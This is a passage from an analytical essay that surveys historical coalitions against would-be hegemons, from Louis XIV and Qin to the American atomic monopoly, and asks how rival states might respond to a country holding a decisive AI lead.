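When Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year in 1908, Britain responded by ordering eight in 1909. In 1912 the British and French navies divided the work, with France concentrating on the Mediterranean and Britain on the North Sea. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 modern capital ships and Germany about 17. Germany was short of the two-thirds ratio Tirpitz had sought, and the French and Russian navies, which were supposed to threaten a weakened Britain, were now on Britain's side.

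In one account, Germany provoked the coalition against itself. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980) is a classic version of roughly this argument, though Kennedy also gives economic rivalry and domestic politics a large part. Other historians think this account overstates Germany's role. Keith Wilson, in *The Policy of the Entente* (1985), argues that British ministers cared most about their empire and wanted good relations with Russia because they could not defend India against a Russian attack. Christopher Clark makes a related argument in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012).

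The sceptics have a good case. The agreements of 1904 and 1907 were bargains about colonies and spheres of influence, and neither obliged Britain to fight Germany. Both also had causes other than German policy. The timing of the first owed something to the war between Russia and Japan, which broke out in February 1904. Britain was allied to Japan and France to Russia, and neither wanted its ally to drag it into the war. The second became possible because Japan had beaten Russia, which left the Russian government weak, short of money and keen to reduce its commitments in Asia.

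It seems most likely that imperial bargains explain why the agreements over Persia and Morocco were signed, and that German policy explains why they turned into something close to an alliance. The agreements didn't require Britain to move battleships to the North Sea, or the British and French armies to discuss fighting together, as they began to do in January 1906. Those talks came after Germany had tried to break up the new friendship by challenging France's position in Morocco, which instead brought Britain and France closer.

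British officials were unsure what Germany wanted. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum that considered whether Germany was deliberately aiming at hegemony or had no clear plan and was blundering from one dispute to the next. Crowe thought it made little practical difference, because a Germany that had grown strong enough without a plan would be just as dangerous. A government can do little to reassure a rival who reasons this way by explaining its intentions.

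The coalition failed to prevent a war and may have made one more likely. German generals watched France and Russia expand their armies and concluded that Germany would do better to fight in 1914 than in 1917. Levy has studied this preventive logic in German decision-making. He and the historian William Mulligan have also examined why Russia took a confrontational line in 1914 even though it would have been much stronger relative to its rivals three years later. Britain's loose commitments also weakened deterrence. The cabinet was divided until Germany invaded Belgium, so German leaders could hope until very late that Britain would stay out.

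The coalition denied Germany a quick victory in the west, but Germany forced Russia out of the war, and the remaining allies needed American troops and money to win in 1918. By then Germany had lost its fleet, its colonies and its monarchy. Germany would probably have been much safer if it had never built the fleet.

### Louis XIV and Nazi Germany

Louis XIV alarmed his neighbours by invading the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, in May 1667. England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden formed an alliance within eight months and pressed him to make peace. This is one of the fastest responses in the record, but the alliance didn't last. Louis bought off the English king, Charles II, with a secret treaty and a pension in 1670, then paid Sweden to change sides. When he invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, England attacked it too.

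A second coalition of the Dutch, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor fought Louis XIV until 1678–79, but he still gained territory from the war. The Emperor could not concentrate on France because he also faced the Ottomans, who besieged Vienna in 1683. In 1684 he and Spain agreed to let Louis keep his latest gains, including Strasbourg, for 20 years. The Dutch, the Emperor and England came together in the Grand Alliance of 1689 only after a run of victories over the Ottomans had freed Austrian troops for the west and a revolution in England had replaced a king friendly to France with the Dutch leader William of Orange. The alliance fought Louis to a standstill by 1697, and its successor fought him again from 1701 to 1713.

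Hitler moved faster than Louis. His opponents were also slow to form a coalition, in their case because early agreements did not lead to one. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, both in breach of the Versailles treaty. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in April and agreed to oppose further breaches. In June Britain signed a separate agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October and fell out with Britain and France. France had also signed a pact with the Soviet Union in May, but never turned it into a working military alliance.

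Levy and Norrin Ripsman asked why nobody attacked Germany in these years, while it was still weak. They argue that Britain was using appeasement to buy time, which was reasonable given how far behind it thought its air defences were. But the plan depended on Hitler not using the time better. In August 1939 he made his pact with Stalin, and in June 1940 he defeated France, whose army was the largest in the coalition against him. He then created a stronger coalition against himself by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declaring war on the United States in December.

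### How long the coalitions took

Each delay in the table runs from the first widely noticed warning to the date when the main members of an effective coalition had united against the leader. A coalition counts as effective if it could stop the bid, even if it needed years of fighting or more members to win.

| Bid | First warning | Effective coalition | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis XIV | 1667: invasion of the Spanish Netherlands | 1689: Grand Alliance | About 22 years | Contained by 1713, but France kept many of its gains |
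| Napoleon | 1803: renewed war with Britain | August 1813: Austria joins Britain, Russia and Prussia | About 10 years | Abdicated in April 1814 |
| Wilhelmine Germany | 1898: first Navy Law | 1907: Britain settles with Russia, after France in 1904 | About 9 years | Defeated in 1918, with American help |
| Nazi Germany | March 1935: open rearmament | December 1941: Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all at war with Germany | Almost 7 years | Total defeat in May 1945 |

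Several of these dates are debatable. Dating the first warning about Nazi Germany to January 1933, when Hitler took office, makes the delay almost nine years. Counting the coalition against Wilhelmine Germany as effective only when the United States joined in 1917 makes that delay 19 years. But no sensible choice of dates shortens any of the delays to a year or two. The time from first warning to final defeat or settlement was about 46 years for Louis XIV, 11 for Napoleon, 20 for Wilhelmine Germany and 10 for Nazi Germany.

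With delays like these, a coalition would form too late to stop a fast-growing leader. In the earlier example, the leader has 40 units of power and the coalition can use 48. If the coalition takes seven years to form and doesn't grow in the meantime, a leader that grows by more than about 2.6% a year will overtake it before it forms. If the coalition takes 22 years, growth of more than about 0.8% a year is enough.

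A coalition that already exists can move in weeks rather than years. Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815. The great powers renewed their alliance on 25 March and beat him at Waterloo in June. Their diplomats were already together in Vienna, many of their troops were still under arms, and nobody had to be persuaded that he was dangerous. The longer delays come from working out whether there is a threat and getting states that distrust each other to agree about it.

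The four cases probably make coalitions look more reliable than they are, because historians tend to identify bids for hegemony after they have failed. *The Past and Future of War* gives these examples of dominant powers seeking hegemony: Philip II's Spain, the France of Louis XIV and Napoleon, imperial and Nazi Germany, and "arguably" the United States since the Cold War. All the European bids on that list failed. A state that expands and then stops in time is less likely to be listed. Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France in turn between 1864 and 1871, united Germany under its own king, and met no counter-coalition. Outside Europe, some bids succeeded outright, as Levy points out about ancient China.

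The study of 1495 to 1999 has less of this problem, because it covers how other states treated the leading land power whether or not anyone later called that power a would-be hegemon. So it is better evidence than the four stories are that great powers tend to combine against a very strong neighbour. But a count of alliances can't show whether they formed early enough or won. Austria, for example, was in the coalitions of 1805 and 1809 and lost both wars.

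States that sought hegemony did not always end up worse off. Louis XIV exhausted his treasury, but he kept Strasbourg and Franche-Comté, and his grandson kept the Spanish throne on condition that the French and Spanish crowns stayed separate. Napoleon and the two German governments lost their conquests and fell from power, but several of their opponents did badly too. The Russian monarchy, which allied with France in 1894 for protection against Germany, fell in 1917 during the First World War.

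## Why did some leading powers meet no effective coalition?

Outside Europe, would-be hegemons have often won. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines whether balance-of-power theory holds anywhere except in modern Europe. The full case studies are in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

Scholars built the theory to explain European history, so its fairly good fit there is weak evidence that it is a general law. The project therefore covered eight other cases, which together span more than 2,000 years. They include the Assyrian empire, Persia and the Greek cities, ancient India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

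Kaufman and colleagues tested whether states mostly respond to a potential hegemon by balancing and whether, as a result, most systems contain several great powers of roughly similar strength. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the potential hegemon, so they classed a state that sided with the hegemon against a local enemy as bandwagoning. They also asked whether states at least tried to balance, since a real effort might have failed for an unrelated reason.

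The second claim fared poorly, because these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". Any collection that includes Assyria and Rome will contain some successful empires, just as lists of European bids for hegemony contain mostly failures, so the editors also checked their results against a larger dataset covering most of known international history. Nexon, reviewing the research in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks that at best a weak version of the theory might survive.

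Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons besides buck-passing why balancing fails. When several neighbours are expanding, states struggle to tell which is most dangerous. Opposing the old hegemon may simply help a new one. Much also depends on whether a conqueror can tax and conscript the people it conquers, because each victory then provides money and soldiers for the next. Geography mattered less than one might expect and had no consistent effect across the cases.

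A balance of power can also survive because new powers arrive from outside. Russia and the United States both joined the European system late and helped to stop states at its centre from dominating it. A state seeking a worldwide AI advantage would face no such newcomers, because every possible opponent is already in the system.

### How Qin conquered its rivals one at a time

Before 221 BCE, China consisted of independent states that fought, negotiated and made alliances much as European states did later. For more than three centuries, they stopped one another from taking over the rest. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE, and later bids by Wu, Wei and Qi failed. Then Qin, on the western edge, conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE.

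*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) traces this success to reforms that Qin began in 356 BCE, when it was weaker than several of its neighbours. Other states had already tried most of the ideas, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to single households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Soldiers who won could expect land, honours and servants, while deserters risked torture or death.

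Before the reforms, Qin started only 7% of the wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals formed an alliance in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it but did too little damage to stop its rise.

For about 70 years, the other states had good reason not to unite against Qin, because it did not look like the main threat. Qi was stronger until 288 BCE, and the six states Qin later conquered fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Several of them finally combined to crush a would-be hegemon in 284 BCE, but it was Qi. Hui thinks Qin became an unmistakable threat only then.

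Qin's rivals still didn't combine. In 279 BCE Qin was planning to invade Chu and asked Zhao for peace, so that Zhao would not attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states could no longer match it even together. They had 27 years between when the danger became obvious and when it was probably too late. Hui allows that the outcome may have stayed open for another ten years, since an alliance beat Qin in 247 BCE. The coalition against Louis XIV, the slowest of the European coalitions, needed about 22 years to form. Qin's rivals failed mainly because they would not cooperate, and much less because they ran out of time.

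Qin also worked hard to keep them apart:

- In 341 BCE Qin's commander invited his opponent from Wei to peace talks, took him prisoner and then seized territory with little fighting.
- In 312 BCE Qin offered the king of Chu 600 li of land if he would drop his alliance with Qi. (A li is about half a kilometre.) He accepted, and Qin handed over six. The king was furious and attacked twice, but lost both times while Qi looked on.
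- In its war with Zhao, which began in 262 BCE, Qin made no progress for two years. It then bribed Zhao's officials to get an able general dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260 BCE.
- After the defeat of 247 BCE Qin paid officials at the court of Wei to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him and the alliance fell apart. It was the last effective one.

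The other states could in principle have copied Qin's reforms, as Prussia later copied Napoleon's, and all of them had tried parts of the programme. But by 284 BCE heavy defeats had left every one except Zhao with few resources for reform, and Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not rebuild their armies. In the final campaigns Qin also paid generous bribes, and each state fought alone.

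Hui compares this with Napoleon, who she thinks came close to doing the same in Europe. Qin's reforms looked like a more thorough version of what other states were doing, so they caused little alarm for decades, while the French Revolution's were so new that they frightened every government at once. Napoleon also relied on allies, who could change sides, for half the troops he took to Russia, whereas Qin raised an army of 600,000 against Chu from its own population. Figures for ancient armies are often unreliable, but Qin does seem to have depended less on allies.

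Qin's dynasty lasted only until 206 BCE. Heavy taxes, forced labour and further frontier wars caused rebellions across the empire. The conquered states did not regain lasting independence, because the Han dynasty soon reunited the empire.

### Why the Greeks invited Rome in

Rome's future victims in the eastern Mediterranean were better at balancing than Qin's victims, but they balanced against one another. Three kingdoms dominated the region in the third century BCE: Macedon, Ptolemaic Egypt, and the Seleucid empire, which stretched from Asia Minor to Iran. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* uses this period to show that when one of three great powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it.

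Egypt declined suddenly in the last years of the third century BCE, when a child inherited the throne during a rebellion. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's foreign possessions between them. Philip then began a violent campaign in the Aegean. Rhodes and Pergamum, two smaller states in his way, asked Rome for help in 201 BCE, and Rome went to war with him the following year.

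The historian Arthur Eckstein, who wrote the project's chapter on this crisis, sees the appeals to Rome as balancing. Weak states looked for a strong, distant partner against a dangerous neighbour, as Walt's theory would predict. Eckstein also argues that Rome was no more aggressive than the kingdoms it fought, which were all extremely warlike. Rome's advantage was that it turned defeated Italians into allies and citizens who supplied it with soldiers, so it could replace whole armies when it lost them.

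Within 12 years Rome beat Philip and Antiochus, who ruled the two strongest kingdoms in the region, and neither helped the other. Antiochus stayed out of Rome's war with Philip, which Philip lost in 197 BCE, and used the time to take Egyptian territory. When Antiochus fought Rome himself, from 192 BCE, Philip helped the Romans. Antiochus lost, and in 188 BCE he gave up most of his lands in Asia Minor.

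According to the historian Polybius, a Greek politician called Agelaus warned Philip in 217 BCE that whoever won the war between Rome and Carthage would not be content with Italy and Sicily. Philip allied with the Carthaginian general Hannibal two years later, but neither gave the other much help. The Greek states had been warned of the threat but failed to combine, and after 188 BCE a coalition would have come too late. Still, it was reasonable for Rhodes to ask Rome for help in 201 BCE, because Philip was nearby and Rome was not. In the 160s BCE, however, Rome made the island of Delos a duty-free port, which took away much of Rhodes' trade.

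### Why great powers seldom combine against sea powers

Rome and Qin conquered their neighbours with armies. Sea powers such as the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth led the world in trade and naval strength but rarely tried to conquer other great powers. Levy and Thompson studied alliances over the last five centuries and found that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when it held more naval power. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups, whereas Levy and Thompson had found the opposite for the leading land power.

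*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post about the article, reprints the article's explanation. States care most about their territory and their system of government. A large army can cross a border, seize land, depose the leaders and impose a new political order. A sea power usually has a small army and can do much less of this. It wants markets, and other governments may resent unfair terms of trade, but far less than they resent an invasion.

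Levy and Thompson also suggest that states may side with the leading sea power for protection against a nearby land power, access to the world's richest economy, or a share of the spoils from a war it is likely to win. Britain helped protect states from Napoleon by paying them to fight him. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) recounts that these states tied down most of his army in central and eastern Europe. They could hardly have balanced against Britain at the same time.

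Blagden, Levy and Thompson (2011) debated the theory in *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory*. One problem is that great powers did sometimes combine against Britain. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought it during the American War of Independence, and Britain lost the thirteen colonies. It is also hard to separate the effect of sea power from that of distance. Austria may have ignored the Royal Navy because it trusted Britain, or because it needed every soldier to watch France, Prussia and Russia. If the second explanation is right, sea powers are safe only while their rivals face closer threats.

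The theory also applies mainly to great powers, and weaker states had much more to fear. Britain used its navy to force China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong in 1842, and the British East India Company conquered most of India.

### American primacy and soft balancing

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had the world's strongest navy, its largest economy and no military equal on land. By the mid-2000s it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Waltz called the situation "unnatural". Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, said in 1999 that France's whole foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. But France remained a US ally, and no group of great powers formed a military alliance against the United States.

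In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that other states were soft balancing against the United States, which means opposing a stronger power through diplomacy, economic measures or institutions. Their main example was the Iraq War. France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution to authorise the invasion, and on 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. Pape thought that steps like these could make American policy more expensive, and might build enough trust between states for more forceful balancing later.

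Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that governments had more ordinary motives. Some wanted money. Russia, for example, sold weapons to China and helped Iran build a nuclear reactor partly to keep its own arms and nuclear industries alive. Others worried about their own region, disagreed with a particular American policy, or wanted to please voters, as when Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, campaigned against an Iraq war in a close election in 2002. A government with such a motive might have acted the same way if the United States had been much weaker, in which case it was not balancing. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander similarly argued that soft balancing is identical to "traditional diplomatic friction" (quoted in Kaufman et al.).

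Brooks and Wohlforth seem to have the stronger argument. Motives are usually mixed, so some of the opposition to the Iraq War may have been partly a reaction to American power, but it did not stop the war. The United States invaded through Kuwait less than three weeks after the Turkish vote. Soft balancing might hurt an AI leader more than it hurt the American army if the leader depended on foreign chips or chipmaking machines.

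The absence of a military coalition is harder to explain because there are several plausible reasons for it. Levy and Thompson point to the sea power's interest in markets. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too big to challenge, and that any state that tried would frighten its neighbours into siding with Washington. Russia and China also had nuclear weapons, so neither had much reason to fear an invasion. These conditions all held at once, and a single case can't show which mattered most.

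In *Grand Strategy*, McCallion (2024) describes a dispute between "primacists", who think that American hegemony is stable, and "restrainers", who doubt it. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* treats the period of unrivalled American power as over, and counts China and Russia as great powers alongside the United States. If so, a rough balance of power took perhaps 25 or 30 years to return, and it returned mostly because China became rich. China has spent some of that wealth on countering American forces, but it would have wanted to grow anyway.

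### Would an AI leader look like a land power or a sea power?

Today's AI leader looks more like a sea power. American companies make money by selling chips and access to models, and a country that buys them keeps its territory and its government. Levy and Thompson's reasons for siding with a sea power apply quite easily to AI. A Gulf state that aligns with the United States can get protection from Iran, more productive industries and a share in the profits of American AI companies. Most states that worry about American AI also have a more immediate worry about a neighbor. If the comparison holds, even a very large lead might attract more partners than enemies, provided that the leader kept selling.

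The argument for the land-power comparison is that a decisive AI advantage would threaten what Levy and Thompson think states care about most, their territory and their system of government. An AI that could disable a country's weapons, take over its communications and direct millions of drones could threaten both, as Napoleon's army did, without having to march there first. The Royal Navy alarmed Vienna less than the French army did largely because it could not reach Vienna. A promise not to use such an AI would reassure other states much less than being out of its reach.

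Both comparisons could be right at different times. A leader might resemble a sea power for most of its rise, and a land power only once its systems were capable enough to coerce other great powers. Its customers would be buying access to better models throughout, so they might not notice the change until they were too dependent to break away. Qin similarly went unopposed for decades while it did roughly what its neighbours did, but more effectively.

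China is likely to see the danger earlier than most countries because it gets less of the benefit. The United States still restricts the sale of its best chips to China. A sea power that withholds access can provoke a violent response. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Middle powers that can still buy what they need have less reason to take risks. A leader could offer them chips and models to keep them from joining China, much as Qin offered Chu 600 li of land. Qin never handed over the land, and a leader that kept its promise would have more success.

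## What did the American atomic monopoly provoke?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest historical case to a sudden breakthrough in AI, because one state held a powerful new technology and no other state could be sure how it would be used. The Soviet Union responded by building a bomb as fast as it could, while much of Western Europe allied with the United States.

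### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin knew about the bomb long before Hiroshima. In 1941 Soviet spies obtained a secret British report on how to build one, and by early 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov was leading a small Soviet project. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, but didn't say what it was. Stalin showed little curiosity, probably because he already knew.

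Stalin gave the Soviet atomic project few resources until the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and put Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites a historian's estimate that the programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms, although the Soviet Union was poorer and devastated by the war. The timing suggests that hearing about a rival's project may provoke a much weaker response than seeing it work.

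Espionage probably mattered less than is often assumed. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, writes that it saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, they would have had a bomb by about 1951 without spies.

The Americans also gave away useful information. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported publication because he wanted to justify the expense and to show scientists what they were allowed to discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem with reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Groves removed the mention from the second edition, but Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the Soviets compared the two and noticed the omission.

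The harder problem for the Soviets was industrial, and in 1946 they were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They took uranium from occupied Germany, opened mines there and in Czechoslovakia, and had the reactor working by the end of the year. Their first bomb closely followed the American design, which spared them the risk of testing an original one.

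### Why the test surprised Washington

Most official American forecasts were several years too late. The table uses those that Burr and Zaidi and Dafoe report.

| Forecast | When made | When others would have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science | September 1944 | Possibly within four years |
| "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
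| CIA director | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, with a remote chance of mid-1950 |
| Several agencies jointly | July 1949 | Probably mid-1953 |
| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Probably mid-1953 |

The CIA made the last of these forecasts three weeks after the Soviet test. Bush and Conant came closest, although they were describing what was possible, and their estimate was too early.

Many officials thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb quickly. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing its industry with America's was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. He also thought the country lacked good uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use what it had. CIA agents had better evidence. They had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled calcium, which is needed to extract uranium metal from ore, but the analysts who wrote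 the forecasts did not take this into account.

The Americans did much better at noticing the explosion. On 3 September 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. More American planes collected samples, the British sent up their own planes after an American warning, and navy scientists found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C. Two laboratories identified recent fission products in the samples. Weather experts traced the air back to an explosion in late August, and the air force concluded that the bomb had used plutonium. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

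The detection system had been running routinely only since that spring, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that many policymakers had been confident enough to oppose building it. Even when it worked, it detected a finished bomb, too late for Washington to do anything about the four years of work behind it.

Stalin had wanted to keep the Soviet test secret so that the Americans wouldn't speed up their own programme, but they more or less did. The test helped prompt *NSC 68*, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the government had not yet approved it when the Korean War began that June, so the bomb was only part of the reason for the build-up. The United States also decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and tested one in November 1952.

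### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions that the Soviet Union rejected. The offer began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the report did not mention punishment for violations because the committee wanted to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union.

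Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made the terms tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The first step would be a survey of Soviet atomic resources. The Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end, and could keep making them for most of the transition.

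Five days after Baruch's speech on 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Each side thought moving first would leave it worse off. If the Soviet Union admitted inspectors, they would learn where its facilities were, and the Americans could then abandon the plan with their bombs intact and a much better list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its main protection against a much larger Soviet army, with no reliable way to tell whether Stalin was secretly building a bomb.

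The United States would have kept an advantage even after disarming completely, because its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. If the disarmament agreement had collapsed, the United States could have rearmed long before the Soviet Union built its first bomb.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war even if it vetoed a resolution. But the Soviets cared about the veto because the United States and its friends usually had a majority at the United Nations. A Soviet scientific adviser warned that any international atomic authority would probably be American in practice.

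The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. In November Stalin had agreed to propose permanent international inspection, so his position was not completely rigid. But according to the Wilson Center account, this doesn't show that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Their doubt seems right, since the Soviet crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented the plan.

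### Allies and leverage

Many weaker states sided with the United States while it alone had the bomb. Most of Latin America signed a defence treaty with it in 1947, and in April 1949 Canada and ten European countries joined it in founding NATO. Western Europeans had more reason to fear the Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions after the war, than the distant United States, which was sending its soldiers home and paying for European reconstruction. This fits Walt's argument that states balance against threats rather than power alone, but it doesn't show how Western Europe would have treated the United States without the Soviet Union there.

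Britain and France built their own atomic bombs even though they were American allies. Congress ended most atomic cooperation with other countries in 1946, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They did not want to depend entirely on American decisions, though they did not fear an American attack. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, and France tested its own in 1960.

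The monopoly gave Washington less leverage over the Soviet Union than some officials had expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had found it wasn't helping in negotiations and switched to supporting international control.

The hardest test came in Berlin in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, although it had no bomb and the United States had dozens. In July Washington sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes had not been adapted to carry atomic weapons. Stalin kept up the blockade until May 1949, when it was clear that the Western powers could supply the city by air.

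The monopoly therefore did not prevent the blockade or end it quickly. It may have limited how far Stalin went, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, but he had good reasons to avoid war with the United States even without the atomic monopoly.

Events after 1949 provide some evidence that the monopoly had restrained Stalin. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South. But the Communists had also won the civil war in China by then, and the historian Burr quotes says that Stalin was more confident in the strength of the Communist bloc, a description that covers both the bomb and the victory in China.

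### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, also argued for threatening war, and one listener remembered him calling for an actual nuclear attack.

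The most practical objection was that an attack would probably have failed. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. It had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe for at least a year. By one rough estimate, millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries would have died.

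Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea was widespread among postwar planners but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders often spoke about it cryptically. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war.

American overconfidence also protected the Soviet Union. Officials who expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s saw no need to start a war in 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a strike more likely. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only from 1950, when it was too late to stop the first Soviet bomb. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* included war among four possible policies that year, but recommended a rapid build-up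 instead. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, the government disowned his remarks.

### How AI differs from the bomb

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the current American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic limited access to a group of companies and other organisations so they could fix their systems first.

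The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945, but for most of that period it had only a few usable bombs, because plutonium and enriched uranium were hard to make. An AI leader would not have to wait years to build up a stockpile, because a developer can copy a finished model almost instantly. The United States also has enough chips to use a new model on a large scale very soon after training it.

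Rivals can probably copy faster too. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test an atomic bomb, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos in six to 18 months. Ferguson thought in June 2026 that OpenAI might already have done so. AI research is much less secret than atomic research was, and Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation that had no equivalent for the bomb.

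A rival that matched the leader's best AI model would still not be its equal. At the end of 1951, two years after their first atomic test, the Soviets had only a handful of bombs they could deliver. A Chinese company with a copy of the best American model would similarly have fewer chips to run it on. The Soviet Union could eventually accept having fewer weapons, because a state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from having more. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a country that caught up once might have to keep catching up.

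Private ownership makes an AI lead harder to keep but also harder for foreigners to interpret. Truman's government owned every American bomb and sold none. AI companies have a strong incentive to sell access to their models because they need customers, and they compete with one another as well as with China. But a company could keep its best model for itself, or the government could take control of it. Neither decision would leave airborne traces that a plane could detect, as a nuclear test does.

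Ferguson is struck by the restraint the United States showed in the 1940s and sees much less of it today, so he thinks China has reason to fear an attack and might act first. He probably gives Truman's government a little too much credit, since it had few bombs, poor maps of its targets and an exposed Europe to worry about. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do with an AI that could disarm its rivals at little risk to itself.

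## Is a rival's interest fixed, or does it depend on the gap?

Suppose an American AI system makes the United States far richer, and China becomes somewhat richer too by buying the new medicines and copying some of the software. Whether China has lost anything depends on what its government wants. A fixed interest can be met by a certain level of safety or wealth, whatever other states have. If China wanted only to feed, heal and defend its people, and nobody used the new wealth against it, it would be better off. A relative interest depends on how a state compares with others. If China wanted to be the leading power in Asia, or to have the most say over the rules of world trade, it would be worse off even though its income had risen.

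A leader therefore needs to know which kind of interest it is dealing with, because sharing its wealth may not satisfy a relative one.

### Putting a number on the gap

The political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote a formula for how states weigh such gains. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work, gives it as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*). Here *U* is the value a state puts on a deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is the other side's gain, and *k* is how much weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. If *k* is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

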